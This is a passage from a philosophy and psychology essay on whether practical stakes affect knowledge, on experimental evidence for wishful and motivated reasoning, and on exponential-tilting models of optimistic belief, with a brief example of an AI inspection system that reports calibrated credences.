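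Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A possible objection is that the owner knows his ship is sound and so has a reason to send her out, but the danger outweighs it. He should then be able to weigh the two, telling himself that there is a serious risk that the ship is unsound, that on the other hand she is sound, and that he must decide which matters more. This is absurd, though it makes perfect sense to weigh the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the chance of rain. Fantl and McGrath conclude that if the risk is serious enough to keep the ship in port, the owner can't use her soundness as a reason at all. People do say things like "she's seaworthy, but I'd better not send her out, just in case", but on Fantl and McGrath's account they are wavering between two views of the matter.

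For almost anything we know, we can imagine stakes so high that we would not be justified in acting on it. If knowledge had to justify action in all those imaginary situations, we would know almost nothing. Fantl and McGrath therefore say that it has to justify action only in the person's actual situation. A visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy thereby knows that it is. An owner who was about to fill the ship with emigrants and had only the placard to go on would not know it. Fantl and McGrath admit that this is counterintuitive. Someone who finds it impossible to accept could give up the first premise. But the other three premises, which do not mention knowledge, would still imply that the stakes affect what a person has reason to believe.

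### A quiz with electric shocks

In a reply published with Fantl and McGrath's essay, the philosopher Baron Reed imagines a quiz that asks when Julius Caesar was born. A correct answer wins a jelly bean, a wrong one brings a horrible electric shock, and silence brings neither. A contestant who remembers that it was 100 BC may sensibly keep quiet while telling himself that he knows the answer, and if he does know it, Clifford's Link is false.

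Reed then adds a second game, played at the same time, in which the same answer wins $1,000 if correct and earns a gentle slap on the wrist if wrong. The contestant should answer in the second game and stay silent in the first. Reed objects that the contestant would then both know and not know when Caesar was born. This objection works against philosophers who think that people may act only on what they know. Clifford's Link is only the claim that knowledge is enough for action, so Fantl and McGrath can say that the contestant doesn't know the date but may sensibly bet on it in the second game. They would still have to accept that anyone could deprive people of much of what they know about history by offering them a jelly bean for a correct answer and an electric shock for a wrong one.

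Reed also answers the argument about weighing. He agrees that nobody weighs a fact against the chance that it isn't one, but he thinks this is because once we worry that something may be false, we stop using it as a reason and consider only how probable it is. We may still know it, in his view. Some limit on using what we know as a reason seems necessary anyway. A person with a credence of 0.99 in each of a hundred unrelated facts may know every one of them, but the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37, so she would be foolish to stake much on the whole list.

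Finally, Reed points out that pragmatic encroachment would make some strange statements true, such as "If she really loved me, she wouldn't know that I cheated on her." Her love would make a mistake worse for her, so she would need more evidence in order to know. Few people would accept this as a reason to think she doesn't know.

Brian Weatherson, in *Interests*, defends pragmatic encroachment with a low-stakes example. Anisa reads in a history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Later she plays a game in which she can win a prize by choosing one of two sentences and saying correctly whether it is true. One is that the battle took place in 1415, and the other is that two plus two equals four. It would be irrational for her to choose the sentence about the battle. Weatherson thinks the best explanation is that she stopped knowing the date when she entered the game. But her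 credences can explain the irrationality without any loss of knowledge. She is slightly less sure of the date than of the sum, and a higher chance of the prize is a reason to choose the sum whether or not she knows the date.

### Other explanations of the bank cases

Reed argues that high stakes raise the standard for action but not the standard for knowledge. On his view, knowledge comes in degrees, and we need a higher degree of it to act when the stakes are high. The husband with the important cheque does know that the bank will be open, but he needs to be surer before he relies on it. This view fits the two thresholds well, but Reed still has to explain why it sounds true when the husband says he doesn't know.

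DeRose's contextualism explains the denial by treating "know" somewhat like "tall", since a person can be tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, how much evidence someone needs for "she knows" to be true of her depends on the context in which a speaker says it. Suppose the first shipowner says that the second doesn't know his ship is sound, and the second says he does. A contextualist can accept both claims, because the first owner has a more demanding standard in mind. A defender of pragmatic encroachment would say the first owner is mistaken, because whether the second knows depends on the second's own stakes. If contextualism is true, the cost of error affects which sentences about knowledge are true but doesn't change the knowledge itself.

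Stakes may also affect how confident people are. Nagel (2008), in *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes*, appeals to what psychologists call need for closure, which helps determine whether a person has settled on a belief. Someone with a lot to lose may keep wondering, and we don't usually say people know things they haven't made up their minds about. DeRose stipulated that the husband's confidence doesn't change, but readers may find it hard to imagine him that way. If Nagel is right, a person's interests do influence what she knows, but through her state of mind, which every traditional theory allows.

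### What people say about the bank

It is not clear that people stop attributing knowledge when the stakes rise, which is what all these theories try to explain. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues randomly gave 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries one of two versions of a bank case. In both versions, the husband, Bob, claims to know that the bank will be open, so participants who merely took his word for it would not create a false difference between the versions. The researchers analysed the answers of the 3,530 people who had understood how important the deposit was.

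When the stakes were low, 85 per cent said that Bob's claim to know was true, and when they were high, 82 per cent did. Some participants might have been describing how things seemed to Bob, so a second question asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. Fewer people then said he knew, 63 per cent when the stakes were low and 58 per cent when they were high. Both differences were small but statistically significant, as small differences can be in a large sample. The stakes had a significant effect on answers to the first question in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan, and on answers to the second in Germany and the United States, so no site showed a significant effect on both.

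Experiments that ask how much evidence a person needs have given different results. Rose and colleagues describe a study by Ángel Pinillos that asked participants how many times a student must proofread a paper for an English class before he knows it contains no typos. The median answer was two when typos didn't matter much and five when they mattered a great deal. But the effect persisted when other researchers replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". Participants may have been thinking about how much proofreading was worth the trouble, which depends on the stakes even if knowledge does not. Buckwalter and Schaffer (2015), in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the evidence best supports the view that stakes do not affect whether people attribute knowledge.

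Later work has made the pattern clearer but hasn't settled what it means. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter and colleagues asked both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. Stakes had no effect when the story fixed the evidence, but they did when participants had to say how much evidence was needed. They conclude that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge differ from how they actually attribute it.

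Dinges and Zakkou (2021) found in *Much at stake in knowledge* that people take back a claim to knowledge when more comes to depend on it. Shurakov (2025) replicated this in *The Stakes Effect* and found the same for claims about what someone else knows. Pragmatic encroachment predicts these retractions, but so does ordinary caution. A person who has told a friend that the bank will be open may take that back when she learns that the friend has an important cheque to deposit, because she doesn't want the friend to rely on what she said.

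None of this refutes Clifford's Link, which might be true even if most people ignore it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their results have little bearing on a theory of knowledge that isn't meant to fit how people talk. But the results do weaken the bank cases as evidence, so the case for pragmatic encroachment depends more on arguments like Fantl and McGrath's. Reed's account of why we don't weigh facts against risks is a plausible reply to that argument.

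### Whether scientists should accept hypotheses

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. They accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

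Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Lewis used in his argument about desire and belief, replied in 1956 that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it. Other people can then combine this probability with their own values. Jeffrey pointed out that a single hypothesis may bear on many decisions. For example, a laboratory may test a batch of vaccine without knowing whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, and no single standard of evidence is right for both uses.

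Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who states a probability has accepted another hypothesis, that the evidence supports this probability. This isn't convincing as it stands, since someone can be 60 per cent confident of rain without having accepted any theory about that figure. But a scientist who publishes a probability also has to decide when to stop collecting data, which model to use and what to count as data.

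Heather Douglas developed this rejoinder in 2000 with a case from research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm about dioxin, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Jeffrey could answer that pathologists should give a probability for each slide and let the statisticians carry these through to the final figure. This would remove some of the hidden choices, but nobody could treat every observation and assumption this way. So Jeffrey's policy keeps values out of the last step of an inquiry much better than out of the earlier ones.

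### A system that reports credences

Suppose an AI system inspects ships for both owners and reaches a credence of 0.6 that each ship is sound. If it can answer only "sound" or "unsound", somebody has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it reports that the first owner's ship is sound, and if he relies on this and sails, his expected utility is −34. With a cut-off of 0.8, it reports that the second owner's ship is unsound, and he gives up a voyage worth 4 to him. No cut-off is right for both owners, so Rudner's argument applies fully to such a system. If the system reports 0.6, as Jeffrey would recommend, each owner can compare it with his own threshold and choose correctly.

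Pragmatic encroachment gives the system no reason to report anything other than 0.6, because in Fantl and McGrath's examples the stakes change while the strength of the evidence stays the same. The view causes difficulty only if the system also labels some of its conclusions as known. At a credence of 0.9, the label could be right for the second owner and wrong for the first, so the system would need to know what each stood to lose. Reed would allow one standard for everybody, but the first owner would have to understand that "known" does not mean safe to act on. A contextualist would warn that the two owners may apply different standards to the word. Reporting the number without the label avoids all three problems.

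Douglas's rejoinder still applies to how developers build the system. Because no inspection is perfect, they must decide which mistakes to work hardest to remove. If the system learns to distinguish ships that deserve a credence of 0.2 from ships that deserve 0.5, the first owner gains nothing, because he would send out neither, but the second owner would send out only the ships at 0.5. Brier's rule in effect gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1. Developers who cared mainly about passenger ships might instead choose a proper scoring rule that gave more weight to errors near 0.91. That choice depends on whose losses matter most, but the system still could not improve its expected score by misstating its credence.

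## Evidence of wishful and motivated reasoning in people

Schopenhauer thought that anyone could confirm through introspection that the will distorts the intellect. Psychologists, and later economists, have looked for this distortion in experiments. They distinguish wishful thinking from motivated reasoning, in which a person searches for and weighs reasons to reach a conclusion she already wants. Wanting something to be true might in principle directly raise a person's confidence that it is, but the most influential theory holds that desire affects belief only when the person can find reasons for the belief.

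### Building a case for the answer one wants

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out that theory in "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990). She argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to assemble a case for it that would convince a neutral listener, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for helpful facts and favour rules of inference that support the conclusion they want. They think they are being objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered other facts and applied other rules if they had wanted a different conclusion. Clifford's shipowner fits this description, since he relied on his ship's long record of safe voyages and would have found it much harder to convince himself if she had nearly sunk on the last one.

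In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made no such difference. In a follow-up, the difference among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious. Kunda and two colleagues showed how facts limit the effect in another experiment, which led some students to think that extraverts are more successful and others to think that introverts are. The students shifted their views of their own characters towards the type they had heard praised, but even after hearing introversion praised, the extraverts considered themselves more extraverted than the introverts did.

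Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how people respond to unwelcome evidence. They told students that a saliva test would show whether they lacked an enzyme, and that a deficiency was linked to disorders of the pancreas. The test strip was plain yellow paper that never changed colour. This was bad news for students who had been told that the strip would turn green if their enzyme level was normal, and good news for those told that it would turn green if they were deficient. Students who got bad news took about half a minute longer to decide that the test was finished. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Students who got bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

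Some of this apparent motivated reasoning could be good sense. Suppose a student who feels well puts the chance that she is deficient at 5 per cent and thinks the test is wrong one time in ten. A good result should make her more than 99 per cent sure that she is healthy, but a bad one should raise the chance that she is deficient to only about 32 per cent, so she has a reason to test again regardless of her wishes.

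In the best-known experiment on political opinions, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that a preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence about three points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it about two points less convincing. After reading about both studies, each side reported being more sure of its original view.

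The students' ratings of the studies are better evidence than their reported changes of mind, because the researchers asked them how their views had changed rather than comparing their views before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, comparing people who saw a piece of evidence with people who didn't. On average, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. An unwelcome study apparently doesn't make most people surer that its conclusion is wrong, even if they think the study is poor.

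### Giving people a stake at random

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty differ in much more than what they want to be true. To isolate the effect of wanting, an experimenter has to assign desires at random. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues assigned people to be plaintiff or defendant in the same lawsuit and paid them to predict what the judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards. But Mayraz (2011) points out in *Wishful Thinking* that people preparing to argue a case may read the parts that help their side more carefully, then base their predictions on what they remember best. Preparing to argue could therefore bias their predictions regardless of what they wanted.

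Mayraz ran an experiment in which participants had no case to argue. He showed 145 Oxford students charts adapted from real share prices, told them that these were wheat prices, and asked them to predict the price on a later day, which would lie between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, and "Bakers" earned more if it was low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy, calculated with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. On average, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123). The gap is small, about 4 per cent of the possible range, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

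The gap was £635 on the charts that participants were least sure about and £269 on the rest. This fits Kunda's theory, since an unclear chart leaves more room to make a case for what one wants to believe. Paying more for accuracy didn't reduce the gap, which was £298 among students who could win a bonus of up to £1 and £645 among those who could win up to £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the results count against theories in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they would lose by being wrong. Mayraz rejected the best-known of these theories, which implied that a bonus five times as large would shrink the gap to a fifth of its size.

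Students who were more confident in their predictions showed more bias, which suggests that the students weren't simply entering numbers they liked because they thought prices were unpredictable. The students also had some reason to err in the other direction. A cautious Farmer might predict a low price so that, if the prediction was right, the bonus would make up for part of the loss. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them lowers the gap to £390.

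The largest set of experiments of this kind uses threats instead of prizes. In the first experiment in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), 60 people in Amsterdam saw a patch of stripes for a fraction of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers did not affect whether they got a shock, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the safe patterns and 68.6 per cent of those that could bring a shock.

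Three further experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money. The difference in accuracy was about 17 percentage points with single patches of stripes, 4 with sequences of patches, and 8.5 when people judged whether a screen showed more red or blue dots. Averaged over the 1,114 people in all four experiments, accuracy was 78.1 per cent for safe patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing.

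Engelmann and colleagues found more bias on harder patterns in all four experiments. With shocks, the bias was about 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Raising the accuracy bonus had no such effect in the first three experiments. When people could lose money on single patches of stripes, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with a bonus of £8. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating more for the larger bonus, but the patches had already disappeared from the screen, so trying harder could not give them a better look.

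The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Those who said they sometimes counted became more accurate and less biased when the bonus was larger. Bias did not shrink among those who never counted. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and had no detectable bias. Larger bonuses seem to reduce wishful thinking by getting people to gather better evidence, and to have no effect when no better evidence is available. Having more at stake would therefore help a shipowner if it led him to survey the hull, but not if it only made him think harder about what he already knew.

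A mistaken belief that the safe answer would protect them doesn't explain people's bias towards it. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) report in an earlier version of the paper that 77 per cent of participants in the experiments with losses understood that only the pattern determined whether they lost money, and the bias was 8.3 points both among them and among the rest. Fear didn't simply make people careless either, since that would have lowered their accuracy whichever pattern threatened a loss. When shown stripes, they were right 71 per cent of the time with nothing to lose. This fell to 60 per cent when stripes threatened a loss but rose to 77 per cent when the other pattern did.

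Schopenhauer's theory was hard to test because he could attribute any overestimate to hope and any underestimate to fear. These experiments make some progress on that problem. A person's bias in one half of the rounds predicted their bias in the other half, with correlations of around 0.5, so people differ consistently. Most leaned towards the safe answer, but some leaned the other way. People who said in a questionnaire that they usually expect the worst tended to show less bias, although this was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

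### Why the effect is often missing

Other researchers have looked for wishful thinking and found very little. In "The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect" (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu showed people grids or jars of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. People gave no higher probability when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In other experiments, people read stories about two rivals, such as parents contesting custody of a child. Making one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival more likely to win, though there were slight signs of an effect when readers stood to gain money from the result.

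Earlier psychologists had reported large effects with decks of cards. They told people what proportion of a deck was marked and asked them to predict whether the next card would be a marked one. People predicted a marked card more often when it would win them something. But if half the deck is marked, neither prediction is better than the other, and someone may as well name the card she would like. Her credence can stay at 0.5. As Engelmann and colleagues report, a 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people's wishes affected such predictions but not their statements of confidence or probability. (In the experiment with electric shocks, the bias did appear in people's confidence as well as in their choices.)

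People may also bet more on an outcome they want without thinking it more likely. A football fan may bet £20 on her own team but only £10 on a team she doesn't care about, even if she gives each an even chance, because she would enjoy winning a bet on her own team more. Economists call this wishful betting. Lahav and Santo (2022), in *Wishful betting*, gave people a stake in the price of wheat by letting them profit from either buying or selling it, much as Mayraz had done. They found wishful betting but no wishful thinking. Someone's bets are usually a better guide to her credence than what she says, but not when she already cares about the outcome.

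Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate Mayraz's result in 2022 and found slight pessimism instead. Engelmann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alexander Coutts that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and one by Kai Barron that found no sign of it when people could win prizes. *Can Wishful Thinking Explain Evidence for Overconfidence?* (Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who rate themselves above average are just hoping for a good outcome. The experiment took performance out of the task, so participants could be optimistic only about outcomes. Only the most optimistic behaved as wishful thinking would predict.

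In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that having a stake in an event excites people, and that they mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. This would explain why people sometimes overestimate the chances of things they dread as well as things they want. But de Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce Vosgerau's positive result, and when they pooled the evidence, it favoured there being no effect.

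In most of the failures, people stood to gain money. Engelmann and colleagues tested whether this matters in a fifth experiment with 600 people. Half the participants began with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared, while the other half began with nothing and gained 50p whenever one did. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8, but the group that lost money showed a bias of about 14 points, while the group that gained money showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction.

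Engelmann and colleagues think that the prospect of a loss causes more wishful thinking than the prospect of a gain, plausibly because losses cause anxiety and fear. Participants who could gain money reported more excitement but less anxiety than those who could lose it. The researchers suspect that the reversal comes from hedging, as Mayraz worried it might in such experiments. A participant who reports that she missed out on a gain still gets the accuracy bonus if she is right. The reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits this explanation. But if anxiety causes wishful thinking, a larger possible loss should presumably produce more bias. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased their bias by only about 3 points, which could be chance.

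The contrast between gains and losses makes sense of a confusing set of results, but other researchers need to confirm it. The research gives more support to the claim that people are slow to recognise a threat when the evidence is unclear than to Bacon's broader claim that people more readily believe what they want to be true.

### The same pattern without a motive

In 2019 Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 people judged politically welcome or unwelcome information. People judged information more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of about 0.25, and liberals and conservatives did so to about the same degree. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that experiments of this type usually can't show that political loyalty distorts reasoning. Information that suits a person's politics also tends to agree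 with what she already believes, and even someone with no wishes would judge it by those beliefs.

Suppose that, in the death penalty experiment, a supporter is 80 per cent confident that executions deter murder, and an opponent is 20 per cent confident. Both think that half of deterrence studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that a bad one is no better than a coin toss. They then read a study that finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should think the study is 34 per cent likely to be sound, and the opponent 60 per cent. They disagree about its quality because each judges it partly by how plausible its result seems, just as we doubt a thermometer that reads 40 degrees on a snowy day.

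In this example the supporter's credence in deterrence still falls, to about 0.63, and an equally good study on the other side would bring it back to 0.8. Prior beliefs of this kind therefore do not explain how both sides could become more extreme, but differences in trust could. If the supporter thinks that researchers who find no deterrence are activists who would have reported that result whatever the data showed, she will ignore their study and update only on the other one, which raises her credence to about 0.90. An opponent with the opposite suspicions will end at about 0.10.

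The supporter may well distrust those researchers because she dislikes their conclusions, but the experiment doesn't show this. She may have learned whom to trust from her parents or from the news she happened to read. Even if her suspicions came from motivated reasoning in the past, she may be reasoning correctly from them now.

A well-known finding that people respond more to good news than to bad may partly reflect the method used to test it. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as cancer or burglary, told them the average risk, and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues used the same method with pleasant events, and people appeared pessimistic instead. They argued that the method can show a larger response to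 one kind of news even when people update correctly.

### Whom people trust when the evidence says nothing

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to remove the influence of prior beliefs. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers on divisive subjects such as crime, immigration and racial discrimination. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they judged how likely the source was to be truthful.

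The message should not have affected how likely participants thought the source was to be truthful. Suppose the message is "higher". A truthful source sends it if the answer is higher than the participant's figure, and a lying source sends it if the answer is lower. She thinks these two cases are equally likely, so the message gives her no reason to trust the source more or less than before, however strong her opinions about crime. Thaler found that people rated a source as about nine percentage points more likely to be truthful when its message favoured their party.

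This result is much stronger evidence of a motive than the death penalty experiment, though it depends on participants having given the right figure. If a participant would, on reflection, put the probability that the answer is higher than her figure at 0.545 instead of 0.5, she should trust "higher" nine points more than "lower" even if she is unbiased. An error of this size would be easy to make, but it would explain the result only if people in both parties systematically gave figures slightly too favourable to the other side.

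Thaler used the same method to test whether people generally trust good news more than bad. The questions covered topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, on which nearly everyone hopes for the same answer. The more than 1,500 participants showed no such tendency. This makes it less likely that the method itself creates the political effect. It also suggests that people do not believe a message just because it is pleasant. They may need to have a side, or some other personal stake in the answer.

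One such stake is a person's opinion of her own abilities, where the bias may depend on whether she expects to learn the truth. The economist Christoph Drobner gave people hints about how their test scores compared with those of others. People who did not expect to learn their true rank gave too much weight to the encouraging hints, but those who expected to learn it soon did not. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced all the tables and figures from his data, which confirms his calculations but does not test the effect again.

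### Whether wishful thinking can be Bayesian

Most of these experiments treat wishful thinking as a departure from Bayesian reasoning, which means always revising one's credences by the standard rule. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking can be consistent with that rule. They think that adopting a goal gives people feelings that others lack, and that people treat these feelings as evidence. The evidence is the gap between how something feels and how they expected it to feel, which Melnikoff and Strohminger call an affective prediction error. Two people who begin with the same beliefs and read the same file could reach opposite conclusions because they adopted opposite goals, even if both followed the rule perfectly.

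Suppose a law student has to prosecute a man in a practice trial. She begins with a credence of 0.5 that he is guilty. As she prepares, she finds that she dislikes him more than she expected to. If, in her experience, she is twice as likely to feel this way about a guilty person as about an innocent one, she should raise her credence to 0.67. A student assigned to defend the man comes to like him and lowers his own credence in the man's guilt correspondingly.

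The calculation is correct, but the prosecutor has misjudged her evidence. If she would have come to dislike any defendant she had to prosecute, her dislike is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent, so her credence should stay at 0.5. If half of such defendants are guilty, her expected penalty under Brier's rule is 0.28, compared with 0.25 if she had stayed at 0.5. Her goal has therefore made her belief less accurate, even though she followed the rule for updating. A person can be a wishful thinker in this way if she doesn't realise how far her goals cause her feelings.

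The same explanation could cover Thaler's result, since a message that flatters someone's party may feel truer than she expected. His design rules out differences in prior beliefs about crime or immigration, but people might still treat that feeling as evidence that the message is true. Engelmann and colleagues tested a different Bayesian explanation, in which people know that they are slow to see threats. Such people would allow for this, and over many rounds their average credence that they had seen a dangerous pattern would equal the true rate of 50 per cent. In the experiment with shocks it was 48.6 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. This counts against the explanation that participants understood their bias and allowed for it, but Melnikoff and Strohminger could say that the participants didn't understand it.

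Melnikoff and Strohminger supported their theory with five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025) checked the analysis for the Institute for Replication in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*. The results of the first three experiments held when they included participants whom the original analysis had excluded for failing attention checks. They could not find the data and code for the fourth experiment, and could only partly reproduce the fifth. Because they reanalysed existing data, the theory still needs a test with new participants.

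### Beliefs that express identity

In all these experiments, researchers infer what people believe from what they say or choose, which can be misleading on political questions. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. About 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the picture of his smaller crowd, compared with about 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. The Trump voters who chose it probably saw that the crowd was smaller, but recognised the pictures and gave the answer that supported their side.

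Paying people for correct answers helps test whether they believe the biased answers they give. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half, so some of the gap did not reflect what people believed. But payment doesn't remove every bias. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered American football fans up to $50 for predicting games correctly, and the fans remained too optimistic about their own teams. Mayraz also found bias in predictions of wheat prices, as did Engelmann and colleagues in judgments of how stripes were tilted. Both studies paid for accuracy, and neither subject bears on anyone's identity.

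Some philosophers think that people who give such answers are expressing a different kind of belief rather than lying. The purpose of such a belief is to show who one is or to hold a group together. Ordinary people seem to recognise both kinds of belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, illustrate the difference with Jane and Jack, who both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied American politics and uses her belief to predict what the markets will do, while Jack's belief signals his loyalty to his friends. In three studies with 1,843 Americans, people expected believers of these two kinds to behave differently, even when both believed the same thing with the same certainty. These results are evidence about how people understand one another and, as Vesga and colleagues acknowledge, only indirectly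 support the claim that there are two kinds of belief.

If beliefs fell into two separate groups, the ones that express identity should also be the ones people hold regardless of the evidence. In *Dimensions of Identity-Representing Belief*, Meyer and Knobe asked people to name a belief of their own and rate, among other things, how important it was to who they were, how much it mattered to their reputation and whether evidence could change it. The ratings connected with identity mostly rose and fell together. Insensitivity to evidence did not follow the same pattern, and in a study of 287 people, how far a belief expressed identity had a correlation of only 0.08 with how subjective it was. There was also no sign of two separate groups, since most beliefs fell between the extremes.

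Meyer and Knobe's results suggest that a belief can be central to someone's identity and still respond to facts, as a doctor's belief in vaccination may be. But they had to rely on people's own opinions of their openness to evidence. If Kunda is right, a person who has built a good case for what she wants to believe will sincerely report that she is following the evidence.

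## Mathematical models of optimistic belief in people and planning algorithms

Experiments show that people sometimes lean towards what they want to believe, more so when the evidence is unclear, but they don't show how much a given wish should shift a given credence. Economists have proposed a formula for this shift, called exponential tilting. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with the outcome's utility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computer scientists arrived at the same formula while designing planning algorithms.

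### The price of a comfortable belief

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer when they dread bad ones. This gives them a reason to think that good outcomes are likely. If hope were free, they would believe whatever they liked, so Caplin and Leahy add a cost for straying from the evidence. Let p(s) be the probability of outcome s that the evidence supports, q(s) the credence that the agent adopts, and u(s) the outcome's utility. The agent adopts the credences that maximise

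Σ q(s) × u(s) − (1/θ) × Σ q(s) × ln(q(s) / p(s)).

The first sum is the pleasure of anticipation. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the agent believes exactly what the evidence supports, and infinite if he gives any credence to something the evidence rules out. If a logarithmic scoring rule graded his forecasts and those of an unbiased expert, he would expect, given his own credences, to beat the expert by a margin equal to the divergence. If the margin is large, he should expect experience to show quickly which of them is right, so a false belief will be hard to keep up. The number θ measures how easily he can bend his beliefs. As θ approaches 0 he has to follow the evidence, and as it grows he can believe almost anything.

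To find the best credences, let Z stand for Σ p(s) × exp(θ × u(s)), and let r(s) stand for p(s) × exp(θ × u(s)) / Z. The values of r add up to 1, so they are themselves a set of probabilities. Substituting them into the expression above turns it into

(1/θ) × [ln Z − Σ q(s) × ln(q(s) / r(s))].

The agent's credences do not affect ln Z. The remaining sum is the divergence of q from r, which is never negative and is zero only when q and r are the same. The agent therefore does best to adopt

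q(s) = p(s) × exp(θ × u(s)) / Z.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 that the shipowner's ship is sound, and his utility is 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. At θ = 1, the factor for soundness is e, or about 2.72. Multiplying 0.6 by this factor gives 1.63 for a sound ship, while the value for an unsound ship stays at 0.4. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives a credence of 0.80 that the ship is sound. At θ = 2, the factor is 7.39 and his credence is 0.92.

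The penalty keeps him from becoming more optimistic. At θ = 1, a credence of 0.80 gives him 0.80 in anticipation minus a penalty of 0.09, which leaves 0.71, more than the 0.60 he would get from an honest belief. Certainty would give him 1 minus a penalty of 0.51, which leaves 0.49, less than he would get from an honest belief.

The formula distorts credences most when the evidence is inconclusive. At θ = 2, it raises a credence of 0.27 to 0.73, the largest possible increase, but it raises 0.99 only to 0.999 and leaves 0 unchanged. This agrees with the experiments in which people were more biased about patterns that were harder to see.

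Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain why people put things off. In their example, someone can do a chore now, for a utility loss of 1, or leave it until later, when the loss will be 0.5 if he is free and 2 if he is busy. The two are equally likely, so he should expect to lose 1.25 by waiting. At θ = 1, however, he believes he has an 82 per cent chance of being free, which lowers the expected loss from waiting to 0.77. The model adds a penalty for distorting his belief, which brings the total to 0.99. This is still just under the loss of 1 from acting now, so he puts the chore off.

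None of this requires the agent to believe things at will. Caplin and Leahy leave open how he distorts his beliefs, but mention selective memory and attention as possibilities. In a second version of their model, he distorts his interpretation of each new piece of evidence and then updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Two such agents who start with different opinions may disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

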